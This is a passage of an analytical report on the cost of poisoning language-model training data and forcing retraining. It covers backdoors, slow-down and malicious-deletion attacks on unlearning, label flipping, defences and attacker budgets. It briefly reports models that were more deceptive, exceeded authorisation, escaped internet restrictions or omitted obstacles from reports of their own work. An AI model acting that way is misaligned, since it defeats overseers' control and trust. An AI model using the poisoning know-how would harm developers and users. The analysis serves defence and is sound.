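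Poison that arrives late in training takes much less retraining to remove. Souly and colleagues trained Pythia on batches made up entirely of poison, starting at three points in a run of 143,000 steps, and four batches were enough for a strong backdoor each time. If such batches arrived at step 142,000, the developer could return to a checkpoint just before them and repeat only 0.7% of the run. If they arrived at step 35,000, the developer would have to repeat 76%. A supplier's poisoned file could arrive all at once if the developer didn't mix it into the rest of the data, but someone posting on the web can't control when the model trains on their text.

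Engineers already return to an earlier checkpoint when the loss suddenly spikes. Google's engineers did this while training the language model PaLM in 2022, and skipped the batches around the spike. A spike shows roughly where in the training data to look, but 250 scattered poisoned documents would be too few to cause one.

### Retraining from scratch

Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, point out that even full retraining can bring the backdoor back if the developer has found only part of the poison. Their method is meant to remove the backdoor in that case.

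The developer doesn't always have to find every poisoned document. To bring 250 gibberish documents down to 100, it has to find 150, or 60% of them. For the agent backdoor with 500,000 documents, it might have to find more than 99.5%, since even 2,500 documents planted a faint backdoor. Poison that needs many documents is harder to plant, but if an attacker succeeds, the developer has to find a much larger share of it.

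A small trial run can't reliably show whether the data is clean enough. If the developer trained a small model on a random 1% of the data, the sample would include only about 1% of the poisoned documents that the search missed, and the backdoor might appear only in the full run. The developer can test checkpoints during the full run, and if the trigger starts to work, it can stop training and search the data again.

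The last table ranks the repairs roughly by cost, using Olmo 3's timetable where it applies. The times for further training and unlearning are estimates.

| Repair | Time | When it is most likely to be enough | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the trigger | Hours | The trigger is a rare phrase, and every prompt passes through the filter | Bad answers to prompts that the filter let through |
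| Further training on clean data | Hours to days | The developer can write examples against the behaviour | The trigger still works, or works again after a later change to the model |
| Unlearning | Hours, once the developer has found the poison | The poison is in fine-tuning data, and an occasional bad answer does little harm | Variants of the trigger still work, or ordinary answers get worse |
| Redo post-training | 9 days | All the poison is in post-training data | The checkpoint from before post-training reacts to the trigger |
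| Return to a checkpoint 40% of the way through pretraining | 38 days | About 250 documents planted a simple backdoor, and the developer has found nearly all of them | The trigger starts to work at a later checkpoint |
| Retrain from scratch | 56 days | The developer has found most of the poison or can leave out its source | The trigger starts to work in the new model |

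## Deletion requests as an attack, and training built for cheap deletion

A developer that finds poison in its model can usually choose the cheapest repair that works. But if it has promised to retrain from scratch whenever a fixed condition is met, an attacker can force it to retrain by causing that condition. Some methods for deleting people's data from models include such a promise. In *Hard to Forget*, Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2022) showed how to exploit it with what they call a slow-down attack. This is the clearest published example of an attack designed to make a developer spend more on retraining.

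Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) include a right to erasure, which lets people require an organisation to delete their personal data. Deleting a record from a database is easy, but a model trained on that record may still reflect it, and researchers have reconstructed training data from finished models. Retraining without the record removes its influence completely, but would be very expensive to do after every request.

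### A guarantee with a retraining rule

In 2020 Chuan Guo and colleagues proposed a cheaper method for simple models, called certified removal. It makes a quick update to the model instead of retraining it, and guarantees that the result is almost indistinguishable from a retrained model. For every set T of possible models,

P(updated model is in T) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in T) + δ

and the same has to hold with the two models swapped. Smaller values of ε and δ give a stricter guarantee. Marchant and colleagues used ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, so apart from a tiny allowance, no outcome could be more than about 2.7 times as likely under one procedure as under the other.

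The developer adds random noise of strength σ when training the model. When someone asks for their data to be deleted, the program uses an influence function to estimate how the parameters would have differed without it. The estimate is always slightly wrong, but the noise hides small errors.

The errors add up over many deletions, so the program keeps a running upper bound on them, called β. Training sets β to zero, and each quick update adds

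γ × ‖X‖ × ‖Δθ‖ × ‖XΔθ‖

Here Δθ is the change in the parameters, X is the remaining data, γ is a constant that depends on the loss function, and the double bars measure size. An update twice as large adds four times as much to β, because Δθ appears twice. Once β exceeds

σε / √(2 ln(1.5/δ))

the noise may no longer hide the error, so the program retrains from scratch and β returns to zero. With the noise that Marchant and colleagues used in most of their tests (σ = 10), the threshold is about 2.3.

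Chuan Guo and colleagues found that a quick update was about 1,000 times faster than retraining. However, the guarantee covers only privacy and doesn't limit how often the program has to retrain, so one person's deletion can use up much more of the allowance than another's.

### The slow-down attack

The attacker in *Hard to Forget* poses as one or more ordinary users. They contribute data, wait for the developer to train on it, and then ask for its deletion. Their aim is to choose a set of examples P that will

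maximise C(A(D ∪ P), P), with every example in P close to a genuine one

where D is everyone else's data, A(D ∪ P) is the model trained on both, and C is the cost of deleting P from that model. In words, the attacker wants examples that look ordinary to anyone who checks them but are as expensive as possible to remove. Retraining accounts for most of the cost, so Marchant and colleagues measured C by how much the deletions would add to β.

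They tested the attack on logistic regression, a simple classifier that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. The data were pictures of handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing, and sensor recordings of people doing six activities. In each case the attacker controlled less than 1% of the training data and submitted deletion requests one at a time. The table gives the retrain interval, the number of deletion requests handled by quick updates before a full retraining.

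| Data | Poisoned examples | Interval without the attack | Interval under attack | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 3s and 8s | 20 | 132 | 8.15 | 94% |
| All ten digits | 40 | 71.6 | 18.5 | 74% |
| Clothing | 50 | 119 | 38.9 | 67% |
| Activity sensors | 20 | 42.2 | 8.95 | 79% |

Accuracy did not change on the pictures and fell by 0.2 percentage points on the sensor data, so an ordinary test of the model would not have revealed the attack. The attacker also did not need the developer's data. When Marchant and colleagues prepared the poison using similar data instead, the interval on the 3s and 8s was 7.88, about the same as before.

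The attack was weaker because the pictures had to look ordinary. When the attacker could change them without limit, the interval fell to 3.54, but the pictures no longer looked like digits. The developer's settings mattered even more. With less noise and a weaker penalty on large parameters, the first malicious request triggered a retraining. A stronger penalty kept the interval above 500 under attack but lowered the model's accuracy by about three percentage points.

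### What the attack adds to the bill

Suppose a quick update costs one unit and a retraining costs 1,000. Without the attack, the developer of the 3s-and-8s classifier makes 132 quick updates and then retrains, so 133 requests cost 1,132 units, or about 8.5 each. Under attack, the average is

(8.15 + 1,000) / 9.15 ≈ 110

which is 13 times as much. Retraining after every request would cost 1,000 units each time, so the attacked system is still about nine times cheaper than having no quick updates at all. The attacker has reduced the developer's savings from 99% to 89%.

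The attacker can keep forcing retrainings only while they have planted data left to delete. Twenty poisoned examples would trigger about two retrainings. In a longer test, Marchant and colleagues planted 500 and deleted them all. The share of requests that triggered a retraining rose from 0.66% to 7.7%, or about 38 retrainings instead of three. That many poisoned examples also lowered the model's accuracy by almost a percentage point.

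A developer could limit the attack by handling requests in batches. If it processed them once a month, it would retrain at most 12 times a year, however many requests the attacker sent. It could also reject training examples with unusually large influence, but Marchant and colleagues point out that some genuine examples have large influence too. Rejecting every such example would remove some of the developer's most informative data.

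Some unlearning methods always run for a fixed number of steps, so the slow-down attack doesn't work on them. The attacker's data might instead survive the deletion or leave the model in an unpredictable state, which would give the developer a privacy problem rather than a larger bill.

### Why language models don't have this weakness

Certified removal works for logistic regression because the loss is bowl-shaped, which makes it possible to put a limit on the error of each update. A neural network's loss has a much more complicated shape. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) explains that some earlier methods for such losses require the maximum rate at which the gradient can change, which is hard to calculate for modern networks. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) says its theory should extend to some of these losses, but leaves open whether the necessary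 assumptions hold for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

A developer of a large language model therefore has no β to monitor and no rule that makes it retrain. It can use unlearning methods that carry no guarantee, for example to remove known poison, and decide for itself whether the result is good enough. Even if certified methods eventually work for language models, they may not bring the weakness back. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* describes a way of adding noise in which the strictness of the guarantee determines the number of steps. An attacker can't trigger retraining in a method with a fixed number of steps.

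Malicious deletion requests can still harm language models, but most published attacks target the model's behaviour. Unlearning teaches a model to treat certain words as a signal to feign ignorance, and *Keeping an Eye on LLM Unlearning* (Ren, Dai and colleagues, 2025) exploits this. If an attacker submits text for deletion that contains unusually many common words, the model starts to treat those words as the signal and gives bad answers to ordinary users who type them. The paper also proposes adding a term to the unlearning objective to keep the forgetting within its intended scope.

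Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning*, designed deletion requests to make a model give a wrong answer with convincing reasoning. In one version, the attacker only chooses which genuine training examples to delete, so the request contains nothing false for the developer to find. *Forgetting to Forget* (2025) describes a request that leaves a backdoor in the model. The model seems to have forgotten the deleted material and passes the usual checks, but a trigger brings the material back.

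Deletion can also activate poison already in the model. According to *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026), researchers have shown this in federated learning, where many participants train a model together. The attacker contributes both a backdoor and "camouflage" examples that suppress it, then asks for the camouflage to be deleted. A developer that tested the model before release would have found nothing wrong, so it should repeat its backdoor tests after each round of deletions.

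The work closest to a cost-imposition attack studies large numbers of deletion requests. In *FIT to Forget*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) list a flood of malicious requests among the threats to a language model and compare it to denial of service. When they applied gradient ascent to Llama-3-8B one request at a time, the model's accuracy on material it was supposed to keep fell sharply after only 25 requests. Removing material in a single round did little harm. Requests often overlap, so processing them one after another repeatedly lowers the probability of the same common words until the model can hardly use them.

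Their own method skips redundant text, chooses a gentler or harsher update depending on the request, and changes only the most relevant layers. With it, models of up to 14 billion parameters kept most of their general ability through hundreds of deletion requests. The material was synthetic and the models had learned it through fine-tuning, so removing facts learned in pretraining might be harder.

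None of these attacks forces a full retraining if the developer keeps a copy of the model from before the deletions. If an update goes wrong, the developer can restore that copy and apply the legitimate requests again in one batch. This takes hours or days of work, and the attacker might attack again, but the developer doesn't have to redo the pretraining.

The developer can also check requests before acting on them. The attacks in *Unlearn and Burn* (2024) depend on nobody verifying that the submitted data was in the training set. *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* (2024) notes that comparing hashes, which are short digital fingerprints, shows whether someone altered a sample before submitting it. These checks would not stop the slow-down attack, in which the attacker requests the deletion of data they really did plant. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) leaves the attacker no text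 to manipulate, because users name only the person or subject they want removed and the developer works out what the model knows about it.

### When regulators have had models deleted

A legal order could force a developer to retrain a model when a technical attack can't, because the order rules out cheaper repairs. Regulators have made companies delete models several times. The law firm Mintz (2024) traces the practice in the United States to the Federal Trade Commission's 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, which had to delete any algorithms that originated "in whole or in part" from illegally collected Facebook data. In 2021 the photo-storage company Everalbum agreed to destroy, within 90 days, models built with its users' data.

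In January 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator ordered the payment company Alipay to destroy a model that estimated whether customers would have enough money to pay. Another company, Kakao Pay, had supplied the data without its users' consent (PIPC, 2025). A Seoul court upheld the penalties against Kakao Pay in June 2026 (Sung, 2026, *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay*), but that case was not about the order to Alipay.

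A company can end up deleting a model even when nobody accuses it of breaking the law. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave the AI company Clarifai nearly three million user photos without telling the users. After the FTC settled with OkCupid in March 2026, Clarifai certified that it had deleted the photos, and told a member of Congress that it had also deleted the models trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026).

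These companies used models to profile voters, recognise faces or score customers, and none was a large language model. Regulators have so far treated language models more gently. Canadian regulators found that OpenAI had broken privacy law in training its early models. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder* lists the company's improvements, including a tool that blocks particular personal details from ChatGPT's answers without changing the model. OpenAI had already retired the early models by the time of the findings, according to Narcity's *OpenAI failed to respect privacy laws, probe finds*.

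Blocking an answer may not satisfy every regulator. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, distinguish between removing knowledge from a model and suppressing it, and suggest that data-protection law may require removal. Developers argued in a consultation by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, that retraining to erase personal data was impractical and that filters should be enough, while civil society groups wanted models that break the law to be retrained (ICO, *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*). The ICO pointed out that an output filter does not delete anything from the model, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publish outcome report on AI consultation series*.

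Even so, the ICO's latest action was mild. In November 2026 it announced that ten large developers had made or promised improvements, such as better justifications for using personal data and clearer explanations to the public (TLT, *ICO Secures Data Protection Improvements From Leading AI Developers*, 2026).

### Could an attacker get a model deleted?

An attacker could try to use the right to erasure by planting text and then demanding its removal. But the right covers only personal data, and gibberish after an odd phrase is not about any person. An attacker who planted real details about themselves would have to identify themselves to the developer, who could probably block or unlearn those few facts.

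Giving the developer illegally collected data and then reporting it would be more dangerous. A dishonest supplier could do this, and Clarifai's case shows that the recipient can end up deleting its models. Read literally, the phrase "in whole or in part" would require deleting a language model over a handful of tainted documents among billions. No regulator has gone that far, and one that considered it would have to weigh the tainted documents against the loss of a model that millions of people use.

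The attacker would also add very little personal data. TLT notes that these models' training data would be expected to include a lot of it anyway. If a few unlawfully collected pages were enough for regulators to rule against a model, they could do so without an attacker planting any.

In the United States, deletion has mostly come from negotiated settlements. The lawyers Gesser, Rubin and Gressel point out that the FTC can often obtain terms in a settlement that a court might not grant. A large developer with an expensive model would therefore have strong reason to go to court instead. But *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* finds that regulators and litigants around the world have begun to ask for models to be destroyed, and in a wider range of cases than at first, so the risk could grow.

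The developer's strongest protection is how long these cases take. OkCupid handed over its photos in 2014, the FTC began investigating in 2019, and Clarifai deleted its models in 2026. Kakao Pay's data went into Alipay's model in 2018, almost seven years before the order. The Canadian investigation of OpenAI took about three years. A language model is usually obsolete well before such a case ends, so its developer loses almost nothing by deleting it.

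Regulators can act faster when a company has just begun collecting the data. UA.News' *Irish regulator halts X AI training on Grok Bot data* reports that in November 2026 the Irish regulator had the platform X stop training on data that its Grok Bot agent had been gathering since late October. A company that receives an order that early may lose a source of data, but it is much less likely to lose a finished model.

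### Splitting the training data

Developers could also prepare for deletions before they train. In 2021 Bourtoule and colleagues proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training. The developer splits the data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' answers, for example by a vote. To delete a record, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. Each model is trained on its shard in slices, with a checkpoint saved after each slice, so retraining can restart from the last checkpoint before the record appeared.

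With 20 shards of equal size, deleting one document costs at most a twentieth of a full retraining. But the saving shrinks quickly when there are more documents to delete. If n documents fall into 20 shards at random, the number of shards that contain at least one of them is, on average,

20 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ)

| Documents to delete at once | Shards to retrain, on average | Share of a full retraining |
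|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 23% |
| 20 | 12.8 | 64% |
| 50 | 18.5 | 92% |
| 250 | 20.0 | 100% |

These figures ignore slicing, which would reduce the amount of retraining somewhat. *Deep Contrastive Unlearning for Language Models* (2025) also states that methods of this kind lose their advantage when developers often have to remove many samples.

If 250 poisoned documents are spread randomly across 20 shards, the chance that at least one shard contains none of them is about one in 18,000. A developer that wanted to remove them all would almost certainly have to retrain all 20 models, so random sharding would not reduce the retraining.

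However, it might not need to, because each shard would contain only about 12 of the documents. Even 100 were too few for a simple backdoor in the 250-document experiments, so 12 would probably do nothing. If the attack's success depended on the poison's share of the data rather than the number of documents, sharding would offer no protection, since each shard would contain the same share as the whole. An attacker would have to plant 2,000 to 5,000 documents to get 100 to 250 into the average shard. At the inclusion probability estimated for web comments, planting 5,000 documents would take about 130,000 comments, compared with 6,500 for 250 documents.

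Random sharding protects much less against large amounts of poison. The 500,000 documents that planted a backdoor in an agent would put 25,000 in each of 20 shards, and nobody has tested whether 25,000 are enough to plant the backdoor.

### Sorting the shards by source

The developer could instead put each kind of source in its own shard. Pages with comments make up about 3.4% of the crawl, so they would fit into one of the 20 shards. If an attacker had planted 250 comments, all of them would be in that shard, and the other 19 models would be clean. Once the developer confirmed the backdoor, it could switch off the affected model immediately and retrain it without the bad documents. Retraining would take about two days, judging by Olmo 3's 44-day main run.

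Sorting reduces the retraining needed to remove the poison, but it also gives the attacker a better chance of planting a working backdoor, because all 250 documents reach the same model. The harm that model could do depends on how the developer combines the models' answers. If the developer averages the 20 models' probabilities for the next token, the poisoned one contributes 5% of the total, and the others would usually outweigh it. An attacker could try to get around this by planting text in several kinds of source, such as code repositories and comments, but would then need enough documents for each.

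The main objection to sharding is that it would produce worse models. Each of the 20 would train on a twentieth of the text, and one trained only on pages with comments would learn little about many subjects. Bourtoule and colleagues, who tested classifiers, found that sharding reduced accuracy more on difficult tasks than on simple ones.

Training 20 full-sized models on a twentieth of the data each takes about as much computing as training one model on all of it, but serving customers would cost about 20 times as much, because every answer would need all 20 models. The developer could make each model smaller, but that would lower quality further. Xu and colleagues call SISA prohibitively expensive for large language models. The developer would pay the extra cost on every answer to guard against a retraining it might never need.

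### Modular models

FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, is a more practical way to keep data sources separate. It starts with a model trained on public data. Each data owner then trains an additional part, called an expert, on their own data alongside a frozen copy of the public model. The finished system combines the experts, and anyone running it can leave one out without retraining the rest.

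This would work well against a dishonest supplier. If the supplier's data went into only one expert, the developer could remove that expert the same day and lose only what the data had contributed. That loss might still be considerable, since the supplier's good data would be removed along with the bad. The experts also never train together, so they may combine less well than parts trained on all the data at once.

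Modular training would do little about poison planted on the web. The public model underneath the experts is trained partly on web text, and every expert depends on that model. Removing experts doesn't remove poison from the public model, and a developer that retrained the public model would probably have to retrain the experts too. Modular training therefore protects best against poison from contractors and suppliers, whose data is often easy to remove anyway.

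A developer that doesn't want to split its model could get some of the same benefit by changing the order of the data. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) proposes exact deletion by deterministic replay, where the developer repeats the recorded training without the deleted documents. Replay saves little time when the poison is scattered through the run. But if the developer put the pages with comments in the last 3.4% of the main run, it could return to a checkpoint from just before them. For Olmo 3, that would mean repeating a day and a half of the main run and then the later stages, which would take about 13 days in total instead of 56.

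However, data used late in training tends to have more influence on the finished model, so the developer would make the attack easier to undo but also somewhat more likely to work.

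## What the attack costs each side

A developer that has to retrain a model pays for the training run again, but not for the earlier research, which usually costs much more. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai divided their research computing between the final runs that produced released models and everything else, such as experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. The OpenAI figures are estimates by Epoch AI, the research group that published the study. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, smaller Chinese developers that publish most of their models, are based on spending they disclosed when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

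| Developer | Period of spending | Research computing | Share for final runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

Each figure in the last column covers several models, so a single run cost less. MiniMax's total also includes Hailuo 02, a video generator that probably cost about $18 million. Without the Hailuo models, final runs took about 12% of MiniMax's spending, or $17 million.

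Frontier runs have become more expensive since 2024. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026, in which the most expensive run so far cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023. Costs have therefore roughly doubled each year, a little slower than the 2.4-fold yearly growth Epoch AI had found earlier. These estimates include energy and wear on the hardware, but not salaries. A reasonable working figure for a frontier run in late 2026 is $500 million, though it could be wrong by a factor of two or three.

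For a smaller model, the cost can be calculated from the amount of computation:

cost = operations / (operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Denain and Wu assume a chip that can do 989 trillion operations per second at its peak. They expect pretraining to achieve 15% to 35% of that, and the chip to cost $1.50 to $3 an hour. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 32 billion parameters, the size of the larger Olmo 3, would need about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train on six trillion tokens. At 25% of peak speed and $2 an hour, that would cost $2.6 million. Across the full ranges, the cost runs from $1.4 million to $6.5 million.

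Denain and Wu don't separate the cost of post-training from that of pretraining, but Olmo 3's timetable gives a rough guide. Post-training took nine of its 56 days. If the same chips ran throughout, it would add about $0.5 million to the $2.6 million. The same share of a $500 million run would be $80 million. The share is probably higher at frontier laboratories, because they do a lot of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, so under Denain and Wu's assumptions each operation costs several times as much as in pretraining.

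### The net cost of retraining

The computing bill overstates what the developer loses in one way and understates it in another. The net cost is

N = C + I + D − V

where C is the computing for the new run, I is the cost of investigating the poison and cleaning the data, D is the loss from delay, and V is the value of what the rerun delivers anyway. V matters because the developer would soon have trained a replacement even without the attack, and the rerun can use newer data and better methods.

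A simple way to estimate V is to treat the model like a machine that its owner replaces on a schedule. Suppose the developer trains a new base model every L months and discovers the poison d months after release. (A base model is the result of pretraining, and a developer can make several releases from one.) If the rerun takes the place of the next planned run, the developer has already had d months' use out of the old model, so

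V = C × d / L

If it takes three months to discover the poison, V is a quarter of the computing bill for a developer that trains a new base model every year, half for one that does so every six months, and the whole bill for one that does so every three months. More frequent replacement therefore lowers the net cost of a rerun, because discovery takes up a larger share of the time between models. If the developer can't bring the next run forward, perhaps because the chips for it haven't arrived, the rerun is almost entirely an extra expense, which makes patching the old model and waiting more attractive.

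New models now come out within months of each other. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Unveils Sol Model Within ChatGPT 5.6*. It released GPT-6 Astra 56 days later, on 3 September, and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after that, on 17 November. If a developer had begun retraining GPT-5.6 on the day of its release and worked at Olmo 3's speed, it would have finished just as GPT-6 Astra came out.

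But releases can share a base model, and poison in the base carries over from one release to the next. The relevant interval is therefore the time between new base models, which is harder to see from outside. In the training data summaries that the EU requires developers to publish, OpenAI states that none of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra is a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model, which suggests that the company trains new base models fairly often.

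Losses from delay are the easiest part of the formula to exaggerate. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to a securities filing, or about $185 million a day. A developer of that size would lose that much revenue only if all its products stopped working and customers never made up the spending, and it would still save the cost of answering their requests. A developer with one poisoned model can move customers to an older one the same day, and loses only the business of customers who need something better than the older model.

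US export controls forced Anthropic to suspend its best models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from 12 June to 1 July 2026, IBTimes UK reports. The $17 billion came in the quarter that began on the day access returned, so the suspension evidently did not drive most customers away for good. But Anthropic got the same models back after 19 days, and retraining would take longer.

Developers also accept delays for other reasons. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says it paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after a security incident in July and held back certain larger runs for longer. A few weeks' delay would hurt a developer less if safety work was already holding up its release.

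### When OpenAI shelved a finished model

OpenAI gave up a finished frontier model in September 2026 for reasons unrelated to poisoning. On 28 September, it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes exceeded its authorisation, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. GPT-6.2 Astra followed 50 days after the announcement, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports.

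Customers therefore waited between 17 and 47 days longer than planned for an upgrade, depending on when in October the release would have been. Meanwhile, OpenAI kept selling GPT-6 Astra and also sold GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company reports that the new Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Losing the model does not seem to have seriously harmed the company, which was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion by the time the new Astra was released.

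How much computing OpenAI lost depends on how it made the successor, and the evidence on that is indirect. The training-data summary for GPT-6 Astra also applies to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", and *Path to Astra* mentions large reinforcement learning runs for "future versions of Astra", one of which restarted on 28 August. Both suggest that OpenAI makes new versions by training an existing base model further. If so, it kept the pretraining and lost only some of the later work. But neither document states which model GPT-6.2 started from, and its version number doesn't show that it was built on an earlier model, since GPT-5.5 was not a fine-tune of one.

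The 50 days are also a poor measure of how long a replacement takes. OpenAI may have begun work on GPT-6.2 before it gave up on GPT-6.1. It also paused training of its most powerful models in September, after a different model got around its internet restrictions, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

Poison in the pretraining data would have been harder for OpenAI to fix if GPT-6, 6.1 and 6.2 share a base model, because a backdoor in that base could be in all three. Shelving one of them would not have helped. OpenAI would have had to find the bad documents and pretrain again, or repair every version. In September, the company had no reason to distrust its data, so it could reuse all of it.

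Replacing a model doesn't guarantee that the original fault disappears. One of OpenAI's complaints about GPT-6.1 was how it reported on its own work. According to the GPT-6.2 system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work.

### The attacker's bill

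Generating text costs an attacker almost nothing. GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most expensive models on the market, costs $40 per million tokens of output, and a smaller model would be much cheaper. Posting the text costs more. The table assumes that a worker paid $15 an hour posts one comment a minute, or 25 cents per comment. It uses the survival rates from Graf and colleagues' study of web comments.

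| | Gibberish backdoor | Agent backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Documents needed in the training data | 250 | 500,000 |
| Comments to post | 6,500 | 13 million |
| Writing the text | $13 | $104,000 |
| Posting it | $1,600 | $3.3 million |
| Total | $1,600 | $3.4 million |

Both totals are probably too low. They leave out the time needed to search the 192,000 pages that the smaller attack would have to try, most of which have no comments, and they don't account for moderation. If websites removed nine in ten comments before the crawl, the smaller attack would cost $16,000. The larger one would occupy more than 100 people for a year even without moderation. Software could post more cheaply, but websites are good at detecting thousands of comments from the same program.

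The agent figure also assumes that 500,000 documents would be enough for a much larger model than the one Hu and colleagues tested. If success depends on the poison's share of the training data rather than the number of documents, the attacker would have to post nearly eight billion comments to match Hu and colleagues' share in a training set of 15 trillion tokens.

The attacker can't tell whether the attack is working until the developer releases a model. They could first test it by training a small model themselves. By Denain and Wu's formula, training a 4-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens costs about $5,000. But the attacker can't learn from this test how a particular developer's filters will treat the text, or whether the developer will drop comments altogether.

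The attacker also has to wait. OpenAI's crawler collected pages for GPT-6 Astra until about May 2026, and the model went on sale in September, so an attacker who posted a comment in April would have waited five months before anyone outside OpenAI could test its effect. If the attempt fails, the attacker has to start again and wait for the next base model. This makes the attack a poor way to disrupt a rival's launch, because the attacker can't choose when it takes effect.

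The attacker's legal risk is harder to price. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to knowingly transmit information or code and thereby intentionally damage a computer without authorisation. If the losses reach $5,000, a first offence can bring up to ten years in prison. The UK's Computer Misuse Act contains a similar offence with the same maximum sentence.

It is unclear whether these laws would cover a comment on a public website. A prosecutor could argue that the planted text damaged the model, which is a program on the developer's computers. The attacker could reply that they posted on a page open to everyone and that the developer chose to copy it. An attacker who wants to force a retraining has to make sure the developer finds out about the poison, but writing to the developer about it would weaken that defence. Demanding money would add a charge of extortion. A contractor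 who corrupts data would also be breaking their contract, and their employer would know who they are.

For an attacker with a career to lose, a 1% chance of a penalty they would pay $1 million to avoid adds $10,000 to the expected cost of the attack, about six times the cost of the gibberish attack itself. An attacker in a country that won't extradite them may ignore this risk. Civil claims threaten a rival company more than an individual, because the company could be made to pay hundreds of millions of dollars in damages in full, while an individual could never pay that much and would risk little beyond bankruptcy.

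### How few labels an attacker must flip

In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues calculate the cost of an attack as the smallest number of false preference labels a dishonest annotator would need to achieve a given effect.

Developers often use preference labels to train a reward model, which scores answers and then guides the language model's training. In the simplest version that Kusaka and colleagues study, the reward model describes each answer by n numerical features and learns a weight for each. Suppose the honest labels are θ_O, and an attacker has worked out a set of false labels θ_A that would produce the reward model they want. The attacker then looks for the smallest change ζ that satisfies

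Φζ = Φ(θ_A − θ_O)

where each column of Φ holds the difference in features between the two answers in one pair. Every permitted change that meets this condition leads to the same reward model. When there are many more pairs than features, a great many changes meet it, and some need far fewer false labels than others.

The researchers tested their method on an existing attack that makes models give longer answers by flipping 5% of the labels. On a dataset of 160,800 pairs, the method needed about 5,600 to 6,400 flips instead of 8,040, a reduction of 20% to 30% depending on the model. On a dataset of 73,907 pairs, the reduction was 8% to 13%. On the smallest, with 3,820 pairs, there was no reduction because the models had more features than the dataset had pairs. Using fewer flips sometimes weakened the attack. In one model trained on the largest dataset, answers became 27% longer instead of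 55% longer.

The method requires much more access than an ordinary annotator has. The attacker must see the whole labelled dataset, know how the model turns answers into features, and be able to change any label. The theory also assumes the attacker can adjust the probability of each label directly, which nobody can do in practice. When training changes the features as well as the weights, as it does in the language-model tests, the method still reduces the number of labels the attacker must flip but no longer guarantees the smallest possible number.

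A false label takes no longer to enter than an honest one, and the annotator gets paid for both, so flipping fewer labels mainly reduces the risk of being caught. At one label a minute, 5,600 flips would take more than 90 hours of consistently wrong labeling, and a developer that gives some of the same pairs to several annotators would have many chances to notice. Even a successful attack would force the developer to repeat only the post-training.

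### Three worked cases

The expected cost that an attack imposes through forced retraining is

E = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × N

where N is the net cost and p₁ to p₄ are the chances that the attack meets each of the four conditions from the first section, given that it has met the ones before.

The table applies this to a frontier laboratory with Anthropic's revenue, a small developer that has released a 32-billion-parameter open-weight model, and a company that has fine-tuned someone else's open model on its own data. The first two both crawl the public web, so they face the same campaign of 13 million comments meant to plant an agent backdoor. The third faces a user who submits 200 false ratings, the number that made a model write insecure code in Hillel and colleagues' experiments. The probabilities in the table are based on judgement rather than measurement.

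| | Frontier laboratory | Small open-weight developer | Company fine-tuning an open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for the rerun (C) | $500 million | $3.1 million | $1,000 |
| Investigation (I) | $20 million | $0.3 million | $30,000 |
| Delay (D) | $110 million | $0.5 million | $20,000 |
| Value delivered anyway (V) | $250 million | $1.0 million | $500 |
| **Net cost (N)** | **$380 million** | **$2.9 million** | **$50,500** |
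| Enough poison gets in (p₁) | 2% | 5% | 30% |
| It does damage (p₂) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Discovery after training (p₃) | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| No cheaper repair (p₄) | 10% | 20% | 90% |
| Chance of a forced retraining | 0.02% | 0.1% | 5.4% |
| **Expected cost imposed (E)** | **$76,000** | **$2,900** | **$2,700** |
| Attacker's spending, without legal risk | $3.4 million | The same campaign | $150 |

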